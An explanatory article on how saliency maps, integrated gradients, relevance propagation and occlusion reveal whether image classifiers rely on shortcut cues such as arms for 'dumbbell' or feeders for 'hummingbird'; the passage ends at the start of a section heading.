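# Saliency maps and feature visualisation: finding out what an image classifier relies on

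## How an image classifier comes to rely on the wrong thing

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and computes a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "hummingbird" or "dumbbell". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to tell classes apart from labelled photographs. Nobody writes the rules they learn, so a network can reach high accuracy by using something that often appears with the object rather than the object itself. Researchers use two families of methods to check for this. A saliency map marks how much each part of one photograph matters to a prediction. Feature visualisation generates a new image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. When that part is the output for a whole class, the result is a class image.

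An early and much simpler-looking case comes from *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a June 2015 post on Google's research blog. It showed four images made by starting from random noise and adjusting it towards what one of Google's networks scored as a dumbbell. The images contain dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues inferred that the network had failed to isolate what makes something a dumbbell, and suggested a reason: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it."

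The "maybe" is warranted. The post doesn't identify the network or its training photographs, or say how many of those photographs showed an arm. It also reports no tests on photographs. Two obvious tests would have been to check whether the score dropped for a dumbbell lying on the floor and whether the network labelled an empty-handed arm a dumbbell. The four pictures support only a suspicion, and judging its strength requires some knowledge of how a network arrives at a score.

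### From pixels to a class score

Much of the research on this problem uses the version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, that its organisers made for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 in each class. The organisers searched for class names and their synonyms in image search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each photograph contained the object. They encouraged the workers to accept photographs regardless of clutter. Each photograph has only one label, so a picture of a weightlifter is labelled "dumbbell", with no mention of the arm. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports that a convolutional network won the 2012 competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for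 the runner-up. Researchers then mostly studied networks of that type.

The neural network in an image classifier is a stack of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and, in most layers, replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, and the outputs of one filter across all positions form a channel. A filter whose weights match a vertical edge gives a high activation wherever the image has one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) reports experiments on a network with 64 filters in its first layer and 256 in each of the next four. In the remaining layers, every neuron takes input from the whole layer below, and the final layer has 1,000 outputs, one per class. Early layers tend to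 respond to edges and corners, later ones to parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to things as complex as a whole building.

The final step is simple arithmetic. Write $\phi_j(x)$ for the activation of neuron $j$ in the next-to-last layer, given image $x$. The class score, or logit, for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k,$$

where the weights $w_{kj}$ and the constant $b_k$ come from training. Suppose one of these neurons has a high activation whenever the photograph contains a bent arm, and suppose its weight for "dumbbell" is positive. Then an arm adds to the dumbbell score, and it adds the same amount whether or not there is a dumbbell in the photograph.

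To turn scores into probabilities, the network applies a function called softmax:

$$P_k = \frac{\exp f_k}{\sum_i \exp f_i}.$$

A class's probability can rise while its score stays the same. If three classes score 3, 1 and 0, the leading class has a probability of about 84%. If a change to the image lowers the other two scores to −2, the probability rises to about 99%, even though the image has become no more like the leading class. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the raw score.

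To set the weights, the training program runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network and computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It then works backwards through the layers, a step called back-propagation, to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. In a procedure called gradient descent, the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

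The same backward pass can also start from the class score instead of the loss and continue down to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. This gives the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, $\partial f_k / \partial x$. It has one number for each colour value of each pixel, which gives how much the class score would change if that value changed slightly. A colour photograph 200 pixels square yields 120,000 such numbers. Simonyan and colleagues used this gradient to produce both their saliency maps and their class images.

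### Why training favours any cue that works

The loss falls when the network gives the correct label a higher probability, whether or not it used the object to do so. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the consequence with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to rely on position and had learned nothing useful about the shapes themselves.

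At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The pictures alone therefore don't determine which rule a network should learn. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues used a network without filters, and they note that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut. The experiment shows that a network can learn an unintended rule, but not which unintended rules a network trained on photographs will learn.

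Many photographs contain objects other than the labelled one, and a classifier can learn to rely on those instead. More than a fifth of ImageNet images contain objects from two or more of its classes, according to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled images and found that more than 75% of those with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) found at least one face in 17% of the images. The share ranged by class from 97.5% for "bridegroom" to 0.1% for a species of saltwater fish, and was more than half in 106 classes. These figures show which cues were available to a network, but only testing the network can show whether it used them.

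Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not at the beach. They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

### Core features, shortcuts and harmful shortcuts

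*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a core feature as one that is always part of the object the class names. The bar and weights, for example, are core features of the class "dumbbell". The paper defines a spurious feature as one that is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it, and gives the example of fingers for the class "band aid".

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) uses sets to make finer distinctions. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain some feature $s$. For example, $k$ could be hummingbirds and $s$ could be bird feeders.

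The feeder is a correlated cue when $C_k \cap S$ and $S \setminus C_k$ both have members, meaning that some images show a hummingbird with a feeder and others show a feeder with no hummingbird. Nearly any feature, even clouds, would meet this condition, so the definition depends on the paper's added explanation that the feature occurs frequently with the object. A correlated cue is a property of the photographs, and it becomes a shortcut when a classifier uses it as evidence for the class. The shortcut is harmful when it triggers the class by itself, so that the classifier predicts $k$ for images in $S \setminus C_k$, which contain no object of class $k$.

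Harmful shortcuts come in two forms, which can overlap. In a class extension, the classifier predicts "hummingbird", for example, for feeders as well as hummingbirds. In a shared feature, two classes have the same cue, and the classifier favours the class that has it more often. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

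Distinguishing harmful shortcuts from harmless ones matters because context is often good evidence. People also recognise an object faster in its expected surroundings, but their judgement suffers much less than a classifier's when those surroundings are missing. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for any rule that passes ordinary tests but fails on different data. This includes a network that labels a cat with elephant-textured skin an elephant, even though skin is part of an elephant. In the narrower sense, a shortcut is a cue outside the object, such as the arms in the dumbbell example.

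By these definitions, the 2015 pictures suggest that the arm was a shortcut but don't show whether it was harmful. The 2023 supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere* shows that later classifiers label some photographs of athletes without dumbbells "dumbbell", but the researchers picked those photographs because classifiers got them wrong, so an error rate can't be estimated from them. The same work also suggests that Google's explanation assumes more than it needs to. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%, which was enough for feeders alone to trigger the class. A network may well have seen plenty of dumbbells without arms and still have learned to treat an arm as evidence of a dumbbell.

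### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

Researchers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on photographs it was not trained on. This catches a network that has memorised its training set, but not one that relies on a shortcut, if the new photographs share the patterns of the old ones. ImageNet's do, because Russakovsky and colleagues collected the validation and test photographs with the same strategy as the training photographs, then split them at random into validation and test sets. Researchers mostly report accuracy on the 50,000 validation photographs, 50 per class, because the test labels are not public, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains.

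There is some direct evidence that the training and validation sets match. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), annotators compared every validation photograph and 12,000 training photographs with typical examples of the same class. They marked differences in sixteen respects, including pose, background and lighting, and the proportions were very similar in both sets. The paper's sentence about its significance test is garbled, so the evidence is in the counts. The annotations record the presence of another object but don't name it, so they are only indirect evidence about arms or feeders.

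Suppose a network labels an image "dumbbell" whenever it contains a dumbbell or a bare bent arm. It goes wrong only on arms without dumbbells. These are rare in the validation set because the organisers searched for images by the names of 1,000 classes, and "arm" is not among them, so an arm appears only alongside something that has its own label. If the network mislabelled twenty such photographs, its accuracy over the 50,000 validation images would drop by 0.04 percentage points. A classifier that calls every hummingbird feeder a hummingbird could lose no accuracy at all, because feeders appear in the training set only in images of the class "hummingbird", and it would make no extra mistakes on a test set with the same make-up. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that people are likely to notice such a class extension only after the classifier is in use.

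Reliance on a feature is easier to catch when another class shares that feature. Fountains also have water jets, and "fountain" is a class, so a fountain labelled "fireboat" counts as an error. But the accuracy figure doesn't show that water jets caused the error. A classifier can also gain accuracy by relying on the wrong thing. *Are we done with ImageNet?* concludes that a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in how its images were labelled. The competition's organisers knew that context was a problem. In 2011 they added a task in which programs had to draw a box around the object, to test whether the programs had learned the object itself "rather than its image context".

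### Three questions about one cue

Three questions about the arm are easy to confuse: what mattered in this photograph, what the class responds to in general, and whether an arm alone is enough for the classifier to assign the class.

A saliency map shows which parts of one photograph mattered to the classifier. If the map for a photograph of a weightlifter marks the arm, the dumbbell score for that photograph depends on the arm, but the score for the next photograph may not. A class image represents the class in general and, as Simonyan and colleagues point out, is not specific to any image. Testing whether an arm alone is enough to produce a high dumbbell score requires images with an arm and no dumbbell, which neither a map of a weightlifter nor a class image provides.

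The Google pictures, which contain both dumbbells and arms, don't show whether the network would label an arm alone "dumbbell". An invented network with two activations, one for a metal bar and one for an arm, illustrates why. Each activation is 1 or 0, the dumbbell score is 6 times the bar activation plus 3 times the arm activation, and the best rival class scores 4. A photograph of a weightlifter scores 9, a third of it from the arm. An image generated to raise the score will contain a bar and an arm, because both raise it. An arm alone scores 3, so the rival class wins. If the weight on the arm were 5 instead of 3, the arm would still contribute to the weightlifter's score and the generated image would still contain both things, but an arm alone would score 5 and the network would label it "dumbbell".

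Testing a network on photographs of the cue alone has a limitation too, because it doesn't show which part of the photograph led to the label. If a network gives the label "dumbbell" to a photograph of an athlete with no dumbbell, it might be responding to the arm, the posture or the gym in the background. A saliency map of that photograph could help to tell which.

Researchers start with a map or a class image, which suggests a cue. They then check that the picture reflects the network, since some of what it shows may come from the method that produced it. Next, they test the network on photographs that contain the suspected cue but not the object. None of this helps with a cue that no one suspects. An arm is easy to spot in a strange picture, but according to Geirhos and colleagues, networks also use high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye, and a person could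 look at a picture of one and see only noise.

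## Gradient maps: which pixels would change the score

For images very close to a given photograph, a network's class score behaves much like a weighted sum of pixel values. The weights in that sum form a saliency map, because each one measures how much changing its pixel would change the score. Simonyan and colleagues built their saliency maps on this approximation, and most later methods in the family are attempts to fix a problem with it.

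### The plain gradient

For a photograph $x_0$ and a class $k$, the approximation is

$$f_k(x) \approx f_k(x_0) + w^\top (x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient of the class score, so a single backward pass produces all of them. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest of each pixel's three colour gradients, which gives the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ the value

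$$M_{ij} = \max_{c} |w_{ijc}|.$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* gives each pixel the largest of its three colour-channel gradients, ignoring sign, so a pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.7. It averages these maps over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. The bright pixels in the averaged map are those where a small change would move the score most.

Ignoring the signs of the gradients loses less than one might expect. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, and they offer a possible reason. A white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient, because brightening it makes it stand out more, while a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative one. The ball is evidence for "ball" in both photographs, so the sign shows which way to change a pixel's brightness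 to raise the score, not whether the object counts for or against the class.

To test the maps, Simonyan and colleagues entered them in the 2013 round of ImageNet's box-drawing task, which also required the program to name the object. A map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it as a starting point for a segmentation program called GraphCut. They took the object's typical colours from the parts of the photograph where the map was brightest (the top 5% of pixels), and the background's from where it was darkest (the bottom 30%). GraphCut then divided the photograph by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of object. They repeated this for each of the network's five best guesses at the class. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on photographs with the object's location marked. Simonyan's network had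 trained only on class labels, but it beat the group's entry from the year before, which had used location labels and had an error rate of 50.0%.

The result shows that the gradient contains information about where objects are. It is harder to say how much, because GraphCut contributed to the successes and some of the errors came from the classifier, whose top five predictions did not include the right class for 17.7% of validation photographs.

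The test has a more basic problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because it rewards maps that fall on the object. If the network relied on the arm, a correct map would mark the arm, so the box would include the arm as well as the dumbbell, and the map would score lower even though it was correct. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) makes the same objection to scoring maps by hand-drawn boxes. Its example is a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the paper's method marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect, and the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction.

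### Changing one rule at the ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what in a photograph had activated one particular channel. Their tool, the deconvolutional network, runs the classifier's layers in reverse. It starts from one layer's activations, with all but one of them set to zero, and repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

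- Unpooling. Many networks have pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The forward pass records where each of these was, and the reverse pass puts the value back in that place.
- Rectifying. Any negative value becomes zero.
- Filtering. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, turn the result into a pattern for the layer below.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvolutional network's unpooling and filtering are the same operations that back-propagation performs. The two procedures differ only at the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the step in each neuron that replaces a negative sum with zero. Back-propagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass, because a small change there had no effect on the output. The deconvolutional network ignores the forward pass at this step and blocks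 the signal wherever the signal itself is negative.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without pooling layers, but the deconvolutional network method failed to produce recognisable pictures from that network's higher layers. They then combined its rule with that of ordinary backpropagation. Their method, guided backpropagation, blocks the signal at a ReLU if either the ReLU's input in the forward pass or the signal coming back from the layer above is negative. The table shows what each procedure passes down through one ReLU.

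| ReLU input, forward pass | Signal arriving, backward pass | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| positive | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| negative | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why guided backpropagation's maps look clean and how they lose information. The method discards negative signals, which come from neurons that lower the score. The number at a pixel then no longer measures the effect of any change to that pixel, and Springenberg and colleagues themselves call it an "imputed version" of a gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that both modified procedures can fail to highlight evidence against the class. When Smilkov and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with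 three other methods, it gave the sharpest maps for some photographs but seemed the weakest at separating two objects of different classes in the same picture. It also fails a test in which researchers replace the network's weights with random ones, so its sharpness is a poor reason to choose it.

The deconvolutional network did reveal a background cue, though. Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected channels and displayed the nine patches of validation photographs that activated each one most, next to their reconstructions. For one channel in the fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects.

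This case is more encouraging than one where a researcher checks a cue they already suspect, because nobody was looking for grass. But the picture doesn't show which class scores the channel raises, or by how much, so it can't show that the network used grass as a shortcut for any class.

### Noise, and averaging it away

Gradient maps of photographs are speckled. Smilkov and colleagues show one for a gazelle in which bright dots lie all over the image and only roughly match the animal. The network might really depend on scattered pixels, or the gradient at one exact input might be a poor guide to which pixels matter.

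They found some evidence for the second explanation. They took a photograph and a copy with a tiny amount of random noise, too little for a person to see, and moved from one to the other in small steps. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed by a substantial fraction of the largest gradient in the image. If the gradient changes that much between two images that look the same, its value for either one is partly due to chance.

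Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph $n$ times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages them:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_s), \qquad \varepsilon_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

"SmoothGrad" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values, and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies. Using 50 copies takes about 50 backward passes instead of one. The best noise level depends on the photograph, and the user has to choose it.

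Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image also means that a SmoothGrad map describes a blurred version of the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, shows that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a different function, the class score averaged over the noisy copies. This equality fails if one averages absolute values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some of the noise pushes pixels outside the range of values an image can have, and that these samples add their own noise to the map. It measures the effect by the probability of landing outside the range, which it puts as high as 12.6%.

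Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye, because they had no correct answers to compare them with. They inspected 200 randomly chosen images and found the maps consistently more "visually coherent" than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, meaning, for example, that the highlights fall only on the object. That is the wrong standard for finding shortcuts, because if a classifier labels bird feeders as hummingbirds, a good map should highlight the feeder. A method chosen because it keeps its highlights on the bird may be the one most likely to hide the classifier's reliance on the feeder.

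The same gradients can also produce quite different pictures, depending on how a program draws the map. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues report that a map can come out almost entirely black unless the program caps the extreme values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

### A cue that matters but has no gradient

Averaging doesn't help with a second problem, which a network with two inputs is enough to show. Let $a$ be 1 if the photograph contains an arm and 0 if not, let $d$ do the same for a dumbbell, and suppose the dumbbell score is

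$$f(a, d) = \min(1,\; a + d).$$

For a photograph of a weightlifter, both inputs are 1. Their sum is 2, which the cap reduces to a score of 1. If either $a$ or $d$ falls to 0.9, the sum is 1.9 and the score is still 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and a gradient map of this photograph would be blank, even though the score depends only on these two inputs and either alone is enough for the full score of 1.

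Researchers call this saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that computes the same function. They note that setting one input to zero doesn't change the output either, so a method that covers up one input at a time would miss both cues.

A common variant of the gradient map multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel. If the score is a weighted sum, this product equals the pixel's contribution. In this example, the gradient is zero and the pixel value is one, so the product is still zero. SmoothGrad fails too. With noise of 15% on each input, a sample has a nonzero gradient only if the sum falls from 2 to below 1, which happens about once in a million samples.

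### Integrated gradients

The gradient is zero for the weightlifter because the score stopped rising some way back. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add up gradients along a route to the photograph. They choose a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any content, usually an all-black one, and move from it to the photograph $x$ in a straight line. The integrated gradient of pixel value $i$ is

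$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the two-input example the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the photograph is $(1, 1)$, so the route passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the score is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. In the first half of the route the score is still rising, and the gradient for each input is 1. In the second half it is 0. For the arm this gives

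$$\mathrm{IG}_a = (1 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\,d\alpha\right) = 0.5,$$

and the dumbbell gets 0.5 by the same calculation. The two add up to 1, which is the difference between the score of the photograph and the score of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any network whose score is smooth enough, as those of ordinary classifiers are.

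A program approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, each of which needs its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer. Completeness makes it possible to check whether the program took enough steps. With 5 steps, each input in the example gets 0.4, and the total of 0.8 is too low. With 25 steps, each gets 0.48 and the total is 0.96.

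#### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on testing saliency methods by experiment. If a map looks wrong, the fault could lie with the method or with the network. If a researcher deletes the marked pixels and the score falls, it may have fallen only because the network had never seen an image with holes in it. They turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. Two of them do most of the work:

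- Sensitivity. If the photograph and the baseline differ in one input, and their scores differ, that input must get some credit. The plain gradient breaks this rule whenever the score is saturated.
- Implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same maps, however differently their layers work inside. Gradients obey this rule, because they depend only on how the output changes with the input.

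If a method must also satisfy completeness and two other conditions, it has to add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the photograph. The other two conditions are that an input the score doesn't depend on gets a value of zero, and that if a score is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. Of all single paths, only the straight line always treats two interchangeable inputs alike.

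This is a strong result, but it doesn't make the map the only valid one. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that averages over several paths also satisfy the axioms and can give different results. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while an averaging method from economics gives half to each. The researchers call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

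#### The baseline can create a false shortcut

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula is zero for any pixel that has the same value as the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no credit, even if the network relies on them. Many dumbbells are black, and because of completeness, their credit must go to other pixels. In a photograph of a weightlifter, much of it could go to the arm. A researcher might then report that the network uses the arm as a shortcut when it relies on the dumbbell.

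Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, list the alternatives people have tried: a white image, a blurred copy of the photograph, random pixels, or the image that differs most from the photograph. Each can hide some features. A white baseline, for example, can keep white objects from being highlighted, just as a black one can with black objects. The expected gradients method draws many baselines, typically from the training photographs, and averages the results, which avoids dependence on one colour but makes the map harder to interpret. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a suspected shortcut, a simple precaution is to make the map twice, with a black and a white baseline, and to distrust any highlight that appears in only one of them.

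Integrated gradients maps are also noisy. Wang and colleagues report that a network's output often rises sharply near the start of the route and then levels off, and that gradients from the level part still add much to the map. Split integrated gradients leaves that part out. Guided integrated gradients takes a winding route instead of a straight one, changing the pixels with the smallest gradients first at each step. It keeps completeness but no longer treats interchangeable inputs alike. Wang and colleagues conclude that visible noise remains despite these repairs.

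#### Credit is not sufficiency

Integrated gradients still can't show whether an arm alone would trigger the class. Three different scores give the arm the same 0.5 and treat a lone arm quite differently:

| Dumbbell score | Gradient for each input at (1, 1) | Integrated gradient for each input | Score for an arm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + d) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (a + d) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
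| a × d | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The three scores differ in how the inputs interact, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address these interactions. An extension called integrated Hessians assigns credit to pairs of inputs, but a 200-by-200-pixel photograph has about 800 million pairs of pixels.

The method can raise suspicions that people would be unlikely to think of testing otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the network was treating the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

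### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The third repair starts from the score instead of from gradients. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) aims to divide the score among the pixels, with positive shares for evidence in favour of the class and negative shares for evidence against it. Plain gradients don't do this, because they measure sensitivity to change and their sum has no particular meaning.

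The procedure gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its score and then hands relevance down one layer at a time, so that the total stays the same. If neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, the basic rule gives neuron $i$ in the layer below the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. Suppose a neuron with relevance 6 has two inputs that contribute 3 and −1 to its sum. The sum is 2, so the first input gets 9 and the second gets −3, which still makes 6. The rule breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 1.01 and −1, the inputs get 606 and −600.

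Bach and colleagues describe relevance propagation as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, and they show that keeping the total constant doesn't guarantee a sensible map. One rule that satisfies the constraint gives every pixel the same sign as the score, so no pixel counts against the prediction. Later researchers have added many rules. One adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent the blow-up, and another weights positive and negative contributions separately, by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ because they give "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", which is again a judgement by eye.

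The method needs only one backward pass, and the main difficulty is choosing the rules. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) identifies this as the main problem with the modified versions, because users have to adjust the settings, or mix several rules, for each dataset.

Researchers disagree about whether relevance propagation solves saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues credit it with doing so. Shrikumar and colleagues reply that the original rules, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, give the same map as the gradient times the input, up to a scaling factor, and that product is zero in the two-input example. Both can be right, depending on how the network computes its score. Take two networks for $\min(1, a + d)$:

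- The first has a hidden neuron that computes $1 - a - d$ and replaces negative results with zero. The output is 1 minus that neuron's activation. For the weightlifter the hidden neuron's activation is 0, so it contributes nothing. If the constant 1 keeps its own share, it keeps all the relevance, and the arm and the dumbbell get 0.
- The second has a single neuron that adds $a$ and $d$ and caps the total at 1. Its two inputs contribute equally, so each gets 0.5.

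The two networks give the same output for every input, but relevance propagation gives them different maps, so it violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues prove this with a different pair of networks, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats their conclusion. Sarpong and Commey list the standard rules as implementation-invariant, but one counterexample is enough to refute that as a general claim.

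Shrikumar's own method, DeepLIFT, also works in one backward pass. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline image. In the first of the two networks, it gives the arm and the dumbbell 0.5 each. DeepLIFT needs much less computation than integrated gradients, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that it too can give different maps for equivalent networks.

### What has changed since 2025

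No gradient method in the recent literature avoids these trade-offs, and Sarpong and Commey argue that none can, because every method has to assume something about what it means for a feature to be absent, or about how to divide the credit. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend a ten-item checklist of what to report with a map. For integrated gradients, any such list should include the baseline, because the choice of baseline alone can determine whether a black dumbbell shows up.

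*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) makes a more radical proposal, which is to compute maps over wavelets instead of pixels. Wavelets are small wave-like patterns that each have a position and a size. The method first rewrites the photograph as a sum of wavelets, where the large ones carry outlines and the small ones carry fine texture. It then takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the strength of each wavelet, and it can also apply SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

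The test compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs with one network. The first part deletes features from the photograph, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks how fast the probability of the class falls. The second part adds features to an empty image in the same order and tracks how fast the probability rises. The score is the difference between the two results, and higher is better. Plain gradients scored 0.008, SmoothGrad 0.010 and integrated gradients 0.000. The wavelet version of integrated gradients scored 0.370, although the paper's figures for the two parts, 0.447 and 0.049, differ by 0.398. A random ranking should score about 0 if both parts use the same filler for missing features, because deleting a random half of the features leaves the same sort of image as adding a random half.

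By this measure, the pixel maps were hardly better than chance. Sundararajan's objection applies here, since images with many features missing are unlike anything in the training set. A low score may partly reflect that. Still, the result is a good reason not to read much into individual bright pixels.

The wavelet version is also useful for finding shortcuts. An ordinary map can mark an elephant's side without showing whether the network used its outline or the texture of its skin. Separating the scales can distinguish the two, and might also expose some of the fine patterns that networks use and people barely see. Kasmi and colleagues added up the importance of each scale over 1,000 ImageNet explanations for an ordinary network and for three that had been through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input. The ordinary network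 relied more on the finest scales than the other three did. These are averages over many classes, so they show a general tendency but don't identify the cue behind any particular prediction.

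## Covering parts of the image, and heatmaps from late layers

Gradients describe how a network's output would change if pixels changed slightly. A cruder method, called occlusion, is to hide part of the photograph and run the network again. This works even when only the network's output is available. Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings.

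### Sliding a grey square

They slid a grey square over a photograph. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the label with the highest probability. If $x$ is the photograph and $x^{(p)}$ is the same photograph with the square at position $p$, the importance of that position for class $k$ is

$$D_k(p) = P_k(x) - P_k(x^{(p)}).$$

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. For most positions of the square, the top label stayed "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. They concluded that the network was "not just using broad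 scene context".

That is a fair reading of the three photographs shown, but the network could still be using both the object and a shortcut. "Tennis ball" is an ImageNet class, so the new label was correct for what remained visible. It doesn't show whether the ball had also been adding to the "pomeranian" score. Covering the ball and recording the raw "pomeranian" score would test this. The probability is less suitable because it also depends on the scores of other classes, such as "tennis ball".

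The user has to choose the size of the square, how far it moves each time, and what fills it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, that gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the network for one map. Larger steps save time but make the map coarser. A square of that size can easily cover both a hand and the dumbbell it is holding, and then the map can't separate them. A smaller square could separate them, but it may hide too little of either to change the score.

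Choosing what to cover a region with is harder. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring a small region often has little effect, because a good classifier can use the surrounding image to make up for the missing detail. A plain colour hides more but adds sharp edges, which can be evidence for another class. In their example, a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background "balloon".

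### A photograph with a hole in it

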